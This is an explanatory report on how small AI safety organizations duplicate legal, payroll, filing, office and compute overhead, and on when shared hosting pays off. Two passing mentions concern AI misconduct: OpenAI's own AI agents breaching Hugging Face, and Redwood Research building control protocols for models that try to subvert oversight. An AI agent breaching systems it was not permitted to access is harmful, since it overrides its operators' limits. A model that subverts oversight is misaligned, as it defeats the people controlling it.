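# Duplicated Overhead and Shared Infrastructure for Small AI Safety Organizations

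## Small AI safety organizations and the costs they repeat

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether people misuse those systems or the systems act against their makers' intentions. Large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Outside these companies, separate organizations, most of them small, test models, do research, write policy proposals, train newcomers or campaign. Each needs a legal entity, a bank account, payroll, bookkeeping, staff, office space and often computing power, and dozens have paid for these separately. They can instead share some of them, for example by operating within an existing charity or renting desks in a building with similar teams.

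The work varies a good deal. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of an online directory, sorts the field into 16 categories, from empirical research and forecasting to newsletters and podcasts. The grantees of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, are a fair sample. According to the funder's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models, Redwood Research develops protocols that should hold even when a model tries to subvert them, and MATS pairs early-career researchers with expert mentors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators when OpenAI's own AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISafety.com, which runs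 the directory, is much smaller. Its *About us* page reports 1.25 salaried employees, many volunteers and about $100,000 a year from one funder.

### How many there are, and how small

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best public count, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one. The same author estimated 400 FTEs for 2022.

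Without the closed organizations and the AI companies' own teams, the count includes 105 organizations with 983 FTEs in total. The mean size is 9.4 FTEs and the median is five.

| FTEs per entry | Entries | Share of entries | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 56 | 53% | 196 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 23 | 22% | 208 | 21% |
| 11–19 | 13 | 12% | 199 | 20% |
| 20 or more | 13 | 12% | 380 | 39% |

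So a little over half of the entries employ a fifth of the people. But not every entry is a separate organization that buys its own administration. Some are government bodies, some are university groups that get payroll and rooms from the university, a couple are lone researchers, and Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the UK's AI Security Institute each appear twice. Removing these cases and the duplicates, by a rough sorting, leaves around 75 independent organizations. Their mean size is between eight and nine people, and the median is still five.

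The table's individual rows are unreliable because the author found organizations with an AI search tool and then estimated headcounts from their websites. In the post's comments, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while the table lists ten. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people did relevant work. The table gives ten FTEs to a Chinese network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no staff according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Commenters named several missing organizations and suspected dozens more. Errors like these can change the total by hundreds, but they would shift the median much only if they leaned heavily in one direction. Very small organizations are probably the easiest to miss, and including them would lower the median.

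In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS tried to map the whole field, including every organization's headcount and annual spending, and MATS planned to publish the totals later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by that contractor, explains why the job is hard. One man appeared in a senior position at four organizations because he had funded many of them and taken on leadership or advisory roles. Contractors aren't counted at all. When asked how many people work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), the writer Benjamin Todd said he was fairly sure it was thousands rather than tens of thousands. Working on misalignment is a looser criterion than being employed at a safety organization, so his estimate doesn't contradict the 2025 count.

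The exact total matters less here than how the field has grown, which is by adding organizations without the average one getting bigger. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits growth curves to both sides of the field. On the technical side, the number of organizations rises 24% a year and the number of FTEs 21%. On the policy side, both rise about 30% a year. Nearly half of the 105 entries date from 2023 or later.

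More small AI safety organizations are on the way. AISafety.com has published a toolkit for founders because, according to *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, the field is "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". In September 2026, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also called for people to launch ambitious new initiatives in *Project Tailwind*.

### Overhead and fixed cost

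Overhead is what an organization spends on running itself (legal work, finance, human resources, premises, management) rather than on research or programmes. A fixed cost stays about the same whatever the organization's size, while a variable cost grows with the number of people or the amount of work. Both overhead and spending on research or programmes can include fixed and variable costs. Desk rent, for example, is overhead that rises with every hire.

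If an accountant charges $5,000 to prepare a charity's annual tax return (a round number for illustration), an organization of five pays $1,000 per person and one of fifty pays $100. Laptop costs, by contrast, rise in proportion to staff. For a fixed cost *F* and *n* staff, the cost per person is *F/n*, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Growing from five people to ten saves $500 per person on the tax return, while growing from fifty to fifty-five saves about $9. The median organization has five staff, so half the field is on the steep part of this curve. Real savings don't follow the formula exactly, because larger organizations have longer tax returns and eventually hire managers that a team of five doesn't need.

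The costs that small organizations repeat fall into four kinds.

The first cost is legal and administrative. A team registers an entity, opens a bank account, takes out insurance, sets up payroll and keeps books. In the United States it usually also wants 501(c)(3) status, which exempts charitable organizations from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Much of this cost is fixed, and it comes before any research.

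Small organizations also duplicate hiring work, though less visibly. Each team writes its own advertisement, designs its own work test and interviews from what is often the same pool of applicants. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found hiring across the field "hyper-selective". Such selective searches take many hours of senior staff time, which is the resource these organizations have least of.

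An office needs a lease, furniture, internet and someone to deal with the landlord. Small teams often find that the available offices are too big for them or that the lease is too long for a one-year grant.

The fourth cost is compute, the processing power for training and running AI models. It is mostly a variable cost, since more experiments use more of it. But organizations duplicate the work of negotiating with cloud providers, configuring machines, and keeping them secure, and they each pay for reserved capacity that sits idle between experiments.

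Operations usually means the finance, payroll, hiring administration, compliance, office and travel work that lets researchers do research. In a team of five, a founder often does this work.

### Many organizations, few funders

A handful of funders pay for most of the AI safety field, so the overhead that small organizations duplicate is largely paid for by the same donors. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven funders and estimates what each gave to AI safety. The 2025 figures add up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million, or 72%. The digest warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice as it passes from one funder to another, but correcting for either would not change the concentration much. Coefficient Giving describes its share of AI safety philanthropy as "concentrated" and asks other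 donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots.

These funders spread their money over many recipients. Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, according to the digest. Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers make their own decisions, made 234 grants totaling $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations that year. About $29 million of that, or 86%, went to AI.

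Suppose a tax return costs a small AI safety organization $5,000. Its founder sees a single bill, reasonably pays it, and gets on with the research. A funder that supports 80 such organizations pays $400,000 in total, but the expense looks normal in each budget. The funder can also pay for a new sharing arrangement, while a founder can only choose among those that already exist.

The separation between these organizations is partly deliberate. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* recounts that from 2015 the largest funder set out to build institutions in a field that had hardly any. Policy groups also have political reasons to stay separate. Coefficient Giving notes that right-of-center groups benefit from identifiably right-of-center funders and European groups from European ones, and that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single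 source. A conservative advocacy group that joined a shared legal body with a dozen progressive ones would save on accounting but undermine much of its purpose. A later section covers the dispute over whether small organizations are wasteful on balance.

The concentration may be loosening. The digest's forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion from the same list of funders. Of that, $1 billion, or 56%, would come from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should add new donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Only some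 of that will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027.

More donors will not necessarily give the field more independent sources of funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the older funders, including Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in AI valuations could shrink most of the field's budgets at once. Each organization's fixed costs, such as filing a tax return, would not shrink with its budget.

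Funders can also avoid paying for the same thing many times by funding fewer, larger organizations. Coefficient Giving has begun to do some of this as well. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million for the month-old organization, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. Resolution still plans to use part of a small regranting budget to support the community infrastructure it relies on. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that started in 2022, has secured more than $30 million from several funders, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports. Both organizations are much larger than the median team of five.

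### Five ways to share

Two of the five shared arrangements can put several teams inside one legal entity.

In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. In comprehensive sponsorship (often called "Model A"), the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the project's staff. In pre-approved grant sponsorship (often called "Model C"), the project is a separate entity that receives the money as grants from the sponsor, so it benefits from the sponsor's charitable status but shares little else with it.

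An umbrella institution is a single legal entity that houses several teams, each with its own name, leaders and budget. The teams can look like independent organizations from the outside, but one board is responsible for all of them, and a lawsuit against one team is a lawsuit against the whole institution. Moving a hosted project from an umbrella or a comprehensive sponsor into its own legal entity is called a spin-out, and it also takes legal work.

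Under the other three arrangements, each team keeps its own entity, shares only a place or a service, and can usually leave by giving notice.

Shared offices spread the cost of leasing and running a building across several tenants. A research hub is a shared workplace that selects its members by field and also offers events, fellowships or support. Some organizations offer space as a sideline. GovAI, a policy research institute, experimented with co-working space in its new London office in 2025.

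Pooled hiring and operations services let several teams use the same recruiters, bookkeepers or payroll staff. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research support expenses for 26 research groups, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. An employer of record legally employs someone and runs their payroll while another team directs their work. This helps teams hire in countries where they have no legal entity.

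Teams that pool compute share a cluster of processors or a block of cloud capacity, so one team can run experiments during hours another isn't using.

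## What a new organization has to set up, and what it costs

A research group of the median size, five people, in California might receive about $900,000 a year in grants (a round figure for illustration). To become an independent charity, the group has to file first with the state and then with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax agency). The government fees are low. The waiting and the hours of work are a bigger burden on the founders, who have to spend most of those hours again every year.

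### Incorporation and charitable status

The founders first create a nonprofit corporation by filing articles of incorporation with a state. They also write bylaws, which set out how the board meets and votes. The board legally controls the money and can dismiss the founders, so the choice of board members is probably the hardest of these early decisions to undo. The group then gets an employer identification number, a tax number that the IRS requires even if the group has no employees. A bank will ask for it before opening an account.

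The organization then applies for 501(c)(3) status. According to the IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?*, the full application, Form 1023, costs $600 and the short one, Form 1023-EZ, costs $275.

Few research groups can use the short form. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1023-EZ* (2025), an organization has to use the full form if its yearly receipts exceeded $50,000 in any of the past three years, or if it expects them to this year or in either of the next two. It also has to use the full form if it has assets above $250,000, has a foreign mailing address, is a limited liability company, or used to be a for-profit business or took over most of one's activities. A group paying five salaries is far over the income limit. The short form suits somebody working alone on a grant of about $26,000, the Manifund average.

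In early 2026, the IRS was deciding 80% of Form 1023 applications within 191 days. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* gives the same figure as of January 26. The IRS was deciding 80% of short-form applications within 22 days, or within 120 days if they needed further review. A group with a one-year grant that files the full form could therefore spend more than half the grant period waiting for a decision.

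The wait may well have grown since. *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS division responsible for these applications lost 723 people, about 32% of its workforce, after January 2025. A government shutdown then closed most of the IRS for 24 business days in autumn 2025. Requests for decisions on exempt status rose from 110,677 in fiscal year 2021 to 142,150 in fiscal year 2025. The division still processed slightly more requests than it received in 2025, but TIGTA warns that the departures may affect the division's later work.

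A group can ask the IRS to expedite its application for tax exemption. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* lists a pending grant as a good reason, provided that losing the grant would hurt the organization's ability to keep operating. A team with one large funder could often truthfully say so. The IRS expedites only applications made on the full form, not the short one.

If the group applies within 27 months of its legal formation, its exemption normally runs from the date it was formed, which makes the delay less damaging. But a cautious funder may still want to see the approval letter before it pays, which is one reason new teams start under a fiscal sponsor.

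Since January 2026, the IRS has also accepted requests for group exemptions, which let a central organization cover subordinate organizations without a separate application from each. The fee is $3,500. The central organization must supervise or control the others, so a group exemption suits a national body with local chapters better than a set of independent research teams.

### The public support test

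A 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation, and private foundations face tighter rules. The classification depends on where the organization's money comes from, so the small number of AI safety funders can make it harder for a group to qualify as a public charity.

The usual test requires at least a third of an organization's income over five years to count as public support. Money from governments and other public charities counts in full. Money from any other donor, including an individual or a private foundation, counts only up to 2% of total gifts and grants.

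Suppose the group raises $5 million over five years, with $4.5 million from one private foundation and $500,000 from public charities. The 2% cap is $100,000, so only $100,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support. That brings total public support to $600,000, or 12%. If the $4.5 million had come from a public charity instead, the group would have passed the public support test easily.

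A group with 12% public support can still pass. Between 10% and a third, the IRS considers circumstances such as whether the organization keeps trying to attract new donors and whether its board represents the public. The calculation may also exclude a one-time seed grant from an outsider. For its first five years, a new organization needs only a reasonable expectation of passing.

A charity that fails the IRS's public support test generally becomes a private foundation, which would hurt some safety groups more than others. A private foundation needs IRS approval before it gives individuals grants for travel, study or similar purposes. An organization that pays stipends to fellows could therefore have to file another application and pay another fee.

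### Registering in Britain

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, charges nothing for registration. Founders usually choose between a charitable company, which they first register with Companies House, and a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), which they register only with the Commission. A CIO involves less paperwork, but it doesn't exist until the Commission registers it, so it can't employ anyone or sign a lease before then.

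The founders apply online with the governing document, details of the trustees (the board members) and a description of what the charity will do and how the public will benefit. All of its purposes must be charitable in law, and a research group will usually rely on the advancement of education. After registration, the charity applies separately to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, for tax reliefs. It reports to the Commission within ten months of the end of each financial year.

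British trustees normally serve unpaid, so a founder who needs a salary usually works for the board instead of sitting on it, and has to find several people willing to take legal responsibility for the project without pay. American founders more often sit on the board and draw a salary.

### Payroll, books, insurance and policies

A founder can be personally liable for unpaid payroll taxes. An employer must withhold income tax, social security and Medicare contributions from each salary and pass them to the government. If it doesn't, the IRS can impose a penalty equal to the missing tax on anyone who was responsible for paying it and willfully failed to. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-EZ*, that can include volunteers. Unpaid board members are exempt if their role is purely honorary, they take no part in the organization's day-to-day or financial activities, and they didn't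 know about the failure. The exemption doesn't apply if it would leave nobody liable.

Small teams often avoid payroll by calling everyone a contractor. If someone actually works as an employee, the organization may owe back wages and fines.

Now suppose one of the five lives in London. The group can register as a British employer and run a second payroll under different rules, or pay an employer of record to do it. If the group opens foreign accounts that together hold more than $10,000 at any point in the year, it must also report them to the US Treasury in a separate filing from its tax return.

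Somebody has to keep the books year-round. Grants often come with restrictions, so the bookkeeper needs to record which grant paid for each expense. The group will need those records for its funder reports and tax return. Sorting a year of card payments in April takes much longer than sorting them each month.

Insurance and contracts need less regular attention. California employers must insure staff against injuries at work, and board members often ask for coverage against lawsuits over their decisions. Contracts should settle who owns the code and the research, which is easier to agree on before there is a dispute.

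The group also needs written policies on matters such as expenses and conflicts of interest. US tax law doesn't require most of them, but the IRS asks on the full annual return whether the organization has conflict-of-interest, whistleblower and document-retention policies, and the answers are public.

### The annual return, and the total bill

Most tax-exempt charities have to file a return every year. The IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026) gives the deadline as the 15th day of the fifth month after the financial year ends, with an automatic extension for those who ask in time. A group must file even while the IRS is considering its application. An organization that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

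Small charities with receipts of $50,000 or less can usually send a brief electronic notice. Organizations with receipts below $200,000 and assets below $500,000 can file a shorter return, Form 990-EZ, according to Tax990's *What are the filing requirements for Form 990-EZ?*, a guide from a filing-software company. The five-person group has to file the full Form 990.

The IRS's *Supporting Statement* estimates how much work these returns take, including recordkeeping and learning the rules. The average full return takes 107 hours and $2,900 in outside costs such as accountants and software. The shorter return averages 69 hours and $600, and the electronic notice five hours and $20. A minority of complicated filers pull these averages above the typical case.

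By the same estimates, the time spent on the return depends little on an organization's size. Filers with less than $10,000 in income spend an average of 44 hours, those between $100,000 and $1 million spend 91, and those above $1 million spend 108. The hours less than triple from the bottom group to the top one, while income rises at least a hundredfold. Outside costs rise more steeply, from $370 to $3,834, so the fixed burden of the return is mainly staff time.

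States and funders can require audits. California requires one from charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue, not counting government grants. Our five-person group is well below that, though a funder might ask for an audit anyway.

The table lists the US costs. The dollar and hour figures are the IRS's fees and estimates, while states and private firms set the other prices.

| Item | How often | Money | Staff time |
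|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation, bylaws, board | Once | State fee, any legal advice | A day or more |
| Full application (Form 1023) | Once | $600 | Preparation, then about six months' wait |
| Short application (Form 1023-EZ) | Once | $275 | Preparation, then about three weeks' wait |
| Policies and standard contracts | Once, then revisions | Any legal advice | Drafting and board approval |
| Payroll | Every pay period | Provider's fee | Checking and corrections |
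| Bookkeeping | Monthly | Provider's fee | Receipts and coding of expenses |
| Insurance | Yearly | Premium | Renewal |
| Annual return, income $100,000 to $1 million | Yearly | $1,437 | 91 hours |
| Annual return, income above $1 million | Yearly | $3,834 | 108 hours |
| Audit, if the state or a funder requires it | Yearly | Auditor's fee | Preparing records |

Over five years, the group would pay $600 to apply and about $7,200 in outside costs for its returns. It would also spend 455 hours on the returns, or around eleven working weeks. A grant for "set-up costs" would therefore cover only a small part of this expense.

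The IRS also puts a dollar value on these hours, which works out to about $29 an hour for filers with incomes between $100,000 and $1 million. That is low for anyone who could otherwise be doing AI research. At $100 an hour, the 91 hours a year would be worth $9,100, more than six times the outside costs.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research is an example of a new organization whose founders did nearly everything themselves. It set out to automate AI safety research with a system that would take a researcher's description of an experiment, rent the computers, write the code, run the experiment and return a report.

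The project grew out of MATS and Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety founders. For most of the first half of 2025, its two founders lived on savings while they wrote grant applications and built demonstrations. None of the applications succeeded. Then an investor who had earlier turned them down came back, and they raised $125,000 through a simple agreement for future equity, under which an investor pays now and receives shares later.

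After months, the two founders still couldn't decide whether to be a charity or a company. One of them got tired of the question and, partly out of frustration with slow grant decisions, spent a day setting up a Delaware corporation through Stripe Atlas, an online incorporation service. The founders split the shares equally, opened a bank account and took the investment.

The founders then had to set up payroll and email accounts, handle state and federal taxes, work with outside lawyers and back-office firms, and draw up intellectual property and founder agreements. They parted amicably in October 2025, but unwinding an equally owned company still took time and care. The remaining founder began working with a new partner in November and separated from him in late January. That split needed less administration, but they still had to put ownership of the work into legal language and settle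 on fair pay.

More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and the rest would have paid two Bay Area salaries for at most six months. At one stage, the founder was spending $5,000 a month of personal savings while waiting on funders. A final effort in early 2026 used about $30,000 of computing and produced strong results on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do machine-learning research. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it.

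The founder asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million for one year, but it declined in April, citing too little research experience. Coordinal is now dormant, though the investor's agreement is still in force. A Delaware corporation must file an annual report and pay a franchise tax even when it is dormant.

Coordinal's founder blames its failure less on administration than on building too much without showing it to anyone, constant fundraising, and competition from AI companies that released similar tools. But he was also running the organization, doing the research engineering and managing the cloud systems, three jobs that he values together at close to $1 million a year at industry rates. He has since wondered whether he needed an organization at all, and whether independent funding with a loose affiliation would have spared him much of the administration. If he had wanted to turn the company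 into a charity, its for-profit past would have ruled out the short application.

### Four mistakes in the first year

An operations specialist who spent 12 years with young nonprofits in other sectors, and who recently began working with an AI safety community, describes four mistakes that new organizations tend to make. The specialist acknowledges having no experience of how these mistakes play out in AI safety organizations, and someone who works in operations has an obvious reason to think that founders neglect it. But Coordinal's story fits two of the four well.

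A new organization may put off governance because a board, basic policies and a clear understanding of who decides what can seem premature for a handful of people, until a funder asks about them or a conflict breaks out. Coordinal had two founder separations in about four months, and legal agreements were a factor in both.

New organizations also postpone dull administrative work, such as setting up data protection, financial checks and records of board decisions. The specialist did this work at a nonprofit fund and found that nobody noticed it, although the fund couldn't legally have taken money or hired people without it.

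Another mistake is to have no regular time for deciding who does what by when. Everything then goes through the founder. This seems less serious when two people share a room than when five people work across three time zones.

The last is to hire in the wrong order. A research founder tends to fill the most visible gap, often by hiring another researcher, when someone to run operations would free more research time. Coordinal's founder seems to have come to a similar view. His $1 million budget included three engineers or researchers, contractors equivalent to about two full-time staff, and a half-time chief operating officer. Operations would have taken up roughly 9% of the team's working time, not counting any administration the researchers did themselves.

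### What the overhead line leaves out

To find an organization's overhead, funders often look at its Form 990. On the full return, a charity divides its spending into "program services," "management and general," and "fundraising." "Management and general" includes accounting, legal work, insurance and the part of the director's salary that pays for running the organization.

A small research group can easily get that line wrong without being dishonest. It has to divide salaries by some reasonable method, but a founder who does administrative work between experiments rarely keeps a timesheet. The group with $900,000 a year might report $45,000 in management costs, or 5%. If its director costs $150,000 a year, spends two days a week on administration and records all of that time as research, the true figure is $105,000, or nearly 12%.

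Reported expenses don't include unpaid work. A founder who lives on savings for six months while setting up the organization and applying for grants adds nothing to them, no matter how much research that work displaced. Many of the smallest projects also don't report a full breakdown of their expenses, either because they file Form 990-EZ, which doesn't include one, or because they are legally part of a fiscal sponsor and file no return of their own.

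This makes the ratio a poor way to compare small organizations. A group that hires a bookkeeper reports higher overhead than a group whose best researcher does the books at night, even if the first group gets more research done. A funder would learn more by asking founders how many hours a week they spend on administration.

### Have AI tools made this cheaper?

Filing probably takes less time and money than it used to, but there is hardly any direct evidence of how much less. The official estimates show no saving. IRS figures for fiscal year 2025 come to about 42 hours and 55 minutes per filer across all types of return. A preliminary estimate for the next round, in the Federal Register (2025), is 43 hours and 17 minutes, with outside costs per filer rising from about $1,147 to $1,188.

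That is very weak evidence about the effect of AI, though. The IRS bases its model on a survey of returns for 2017 and 2018, and its yearly updates account for changes in the law, the economy and the number of filers. The estimates might therefore not reflect treasurers' use of chatbots last year, even if it was widespread.

Coordinal is a better test in one respect, because its founder used AI agents very heavily. The agents wrote most of a codebase of about 350,000 lines, but he still had to manage lawyers and back-office firms, run payroll and negotiate two separations. Incorporation was the quickest step because of a standard online package that had existed for years, not because of the agents.

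AI tools should help most with drafting policies, reading instructions and sorting expenses, which account for a good part of the work in the table. They can do little to shorten a six-month queue at the IRS or resolve a conflict between founders. If a founder lets an AI agent run payroll and knowingly leaves a tax bill unpaid, the IRS will still penalize the founder, so it is still worth paying a professional to check the filings.

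## When repeated costs are wasteful

A repeated cost is wasteful only if someone could avoid it for less than it costs. Eighty organizations could avoid paying for eighty tax returns by joining a host (a charity that takes a project in and handles its administration), but the host also has to pay accountants, and it usually charges a percentage of the project's budget. The organizations may also do different or better work because they are separate.

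### The break-even budget

Suppose hosting saves a project *S* dollars a year on its own administration, and the host charges a share *f* of the project's annual budget *B*. Hosting is cheaper when *fB* is less than *S*, so the break-even budget is *S/f*.

Hosts' fees vary, but 7% is a reasonable starting figure. *S* is harder to estimate. One commenter in a forum debate about fiscal sponsorship put the total saving in fixed costs in the low tens of thousands of dollars a year, including about $10,000 for a law firm to register the charity to raise money in every US state. If *S* is $30,000, the break-even budget is about $430,000. If the project would otherwise have to hire someone to run operations, *S* might be $120,000 (an illustrative round figure), and the break-even budget would be about $1.7 million.

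| Yearly saving | 5% fee | 7% fee | 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $600,000 | $430,000 | $300,000 |
| $60,000 | $1.2 million | $860,000 | $600,000 |
| $120,000 | $2.4 million | $1.7 million | $1.2 million |

The five-person group from the previous section, with $900,000 a year, would pay $63,000 a year to a host that charges 7%. It would lose $33,000 a year at the low estimate of *S* and gain $57,000 a year at the high estimate.

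The value of founder time can decide whether a group breaks even with a host. If the $30,000 includes only money and not time, the group breaks even once the host also frees $33,000 worth of its time. At $100 an hour, that is 330 hours a year, or a little over six hours a week. At the $29 an hour that the IRS's estimates imply, it is about 22 hours a week, which no founder of a five-person group should be spending on paperwork. A host never takes over all of the administration, because the founder still has to approve expenses, choose staff and report to funders.

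A host can also let a team start sooner. If the earlier start is worth *D* dollars and the team stays for *T* years, the break-even budget becomes *(S + D/T)/f*. Suppose the group would otherwise spend $75,000 paying its staff for a month in which they can't work. With *S* at $30,000 and a two-year stay, the break-even budget is about $960,000, so the group should accept the host. With a five-year stay, it is about $640,000, and the group would do better alone. This calculation ignores the cost of moving out, but it helps explain why sponsors mostly serve young or temporary projects.

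People who have done this work give very different estimates of how long it takes. Peter Wildeford, an executive at Rethink Priorities, believes that his organization, a research nonprofit that hosts other projects, saved Epoch AI hundreds of hours and at least a year of waiting. Someone who had set up a British charity thought the whole process would have taken under ten hours of work and a few months' wait with a knowledgeable lawyer. Wildeford was describing a service that he sells, but his estimate also covered payroll, a hiring round and the search for a chief operating officer, as well as registration.

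A funder should judge hosting by comparing what the host spends on serving a group with what the group would spend on its own, rather than by the fee. Suppose hosting saves a group $50,000 a year before the fee, and the host spends $40,000 on serving it. If the fee is $63,000, the group leaves, and the funder's grants then cover $10,000 more in administration each year. This is likely when the fee is a percentage of the budget and a project's budget grows faster than its paperwork.

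None of these sums is large next to the field's funding. If each of the roughly 75 independent organizations saved $30,000 a year, the total would be $2.25 million. At $120,000 each, it would be $9 million. That is 0.4% to 1.6% of the estimated $554 million that funders gave to AI safety in 2025, even if sharing cost nothing. If having many small organizations is a serious waste, it must be for some reason other than these costs, such as distracted founders, bad management or several teams doing the same research.

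### What a newcomer adds and what it takes

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary markets. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) models firms that each pay a set-up cost to enter a market and then compete. A firm enters if it expects a profit. A planner who could choose only the number of firms would instead consider how much each firm adds to total surplus, which is buyers' gains plus firms' profits.

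The effect of one more firm on the total surplus *W* is

*W′(N) = π + N(P − c′) × dq/dN*

where *N* is the number of firms, *π* is a firm's profit after the set-up cost, *P* is the price, *c′* is the cost of making one more unit, and *dq/dN* is the change in each firm's output when another one enters. If the newcomer takes customers from the others, *dq/dN* is negative. If the price is also above *c′*, each lost sale was worth more than it cost to make, so society gains less from the newcomer than the newcomer earns. Firms keep entering until profit falls to zero, and by then the last ones in have reduced the total surplus.

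Many more firms can enter than is best. In a simple version of the model with identical products and a straight-line demand curve, if the best number of firms is 3, 5 or 8, the number that enters is 7, 13 or 26. The loss is only 7.8%, 5.2% or 3.8% respectively of the maximum benefit the market could yield, because the extra competition also lowers prices. Lower set-up costs shrink the loss further, as long as competition pushes prices towards cost.

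The result is much worse if the firms behave as a cartel. Total output is then the same no matter how many firms there are, so one would be enough. Each new firm only takes a share of the existing sales and adds another set-up cost. As set-up costs get small, more firms enter until the loss reaches half of the potential surplus.

All of this assumes identical products. When buyers value variety, a new firm adds value that it can't fully charge for, and Mankiw and Whinston add a positive term to the equation for this. In one well-known version of the model, the value of variety is always large enough that too few firms enter. Under other assumptions about demand, too many do. Even with identical products, a market can have one firm too few, because a sole seller doesn't capture all the value of its product. In one of their examples, the market loses about a quarter of the potential surplus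 because that firm doesn't enter.

By this reasoning, a fifth organization that uses the same donor's money to run the same tests on the same models is mostly repeating a set-up cost. But an organization that takes up a problem nobody else is working on can be worth several times its legal fees, even if its administration is just as inefficient.

### Donors in place of customers

The analogy needs some adjustment because donors, rather than customers, pay for AI safety research. A newcomer takes grants, researchers and mentors from other organizations instead of sales. If the total amount of grant money is fixed, the field resembles the cartel. If the newcomer attracts a donor who would otherwise have given nothing, it takes no money from other organizations. Hiring a researcher from another group hurts the field only if that researcher was doing better work there.

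These effects are hard to measure. Radio is a useful comparison because its listeners, like the people AI safety work is meant to benefit, don't pay for it directly. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses advertising prices, station numbers and audience figures from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue change as stations are added. AI safety organizations have no equivalent of audience figures. One participant in a debate about founders suggested that these organizations get their feedback mainly from funders, the large AI companies and social prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area.

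Organizations that support other organizations could have paying customers. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues that they would allocate resources better if they relied on revenue instead of spending other people's money. This makes sense for a payroll service or an office. Most of the revenue would still ultimately come from grants, but each team could stop paying for a service it didn't find useful.

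Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money, so it often funds both the newcomer and the organizations that lose staff to it. Unlike an ordinary entrant, it therefore has a reason to care about those organizations' losses, which is an advantage over a market. It is in much the same position as the planner in the model, except that it has to judge the value of the research without prices.

Merging organizations would make donors' choices less informative. Suppose two charities run two programmes each, and a donor gives to a charity if they prefer at least one of its programmes to at least one of the other's. Of the 24 ways to rank the four programmes, 20 are consistent with a gift to the first charity, so the gift reveals almost nothing about which programme the donor likes. If each charity ran a single programme, the gift would show which one the donor preferred. This matters less for a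 large funder, which can restrict its grant to one programme or explain what it wants.

### Gooen's case for larger organizations

Ozzie Gooen runs QURI, a research group that had two people when he wrote *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (2023). EA is effective altruism, the movement behind much of the early funding for AI safety. Gooen wrote the essay quickly and asks readers to treat it with caution, but it describes in detail what small organizations lose, and little of it is about accounting fees.

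Gooen's main complaint is that people can't easily move between small organizations. A manager in a large organization can move a few good people onto an urgent project for two months. Nobody has the authority to do that across ten small charities, whose directors also tend to hold the relationships with funders. An employee who wants to try a different team usually has to quit and apply elsewhere, which Gooen thinks can take from two to more than six months.

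Small organizations also do basic things badly or spend a lot of time learning to do them. Gooen spent months on problems such as choosing accountants and setting up internal payments. QURI later became a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, which he calls a solid win.

He also dislikes that having many small charities means having many boards. A manager works full time and answers to someone. Board members typically do the job unpaid and on the side, and the team they are supposed to oversee often chose them.

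Small organizations are also slow to close. A large organization can end a project and move its best people to another one. A small charity applies for its next grant, waits two to six months, is rejected, and tries one or two more funders before it cuts staff. Gooen describes some organizations that survive as shells on very little money. Funders add to the delay when they politely recommend trying elsewhere instead of telling a team that it should stop.

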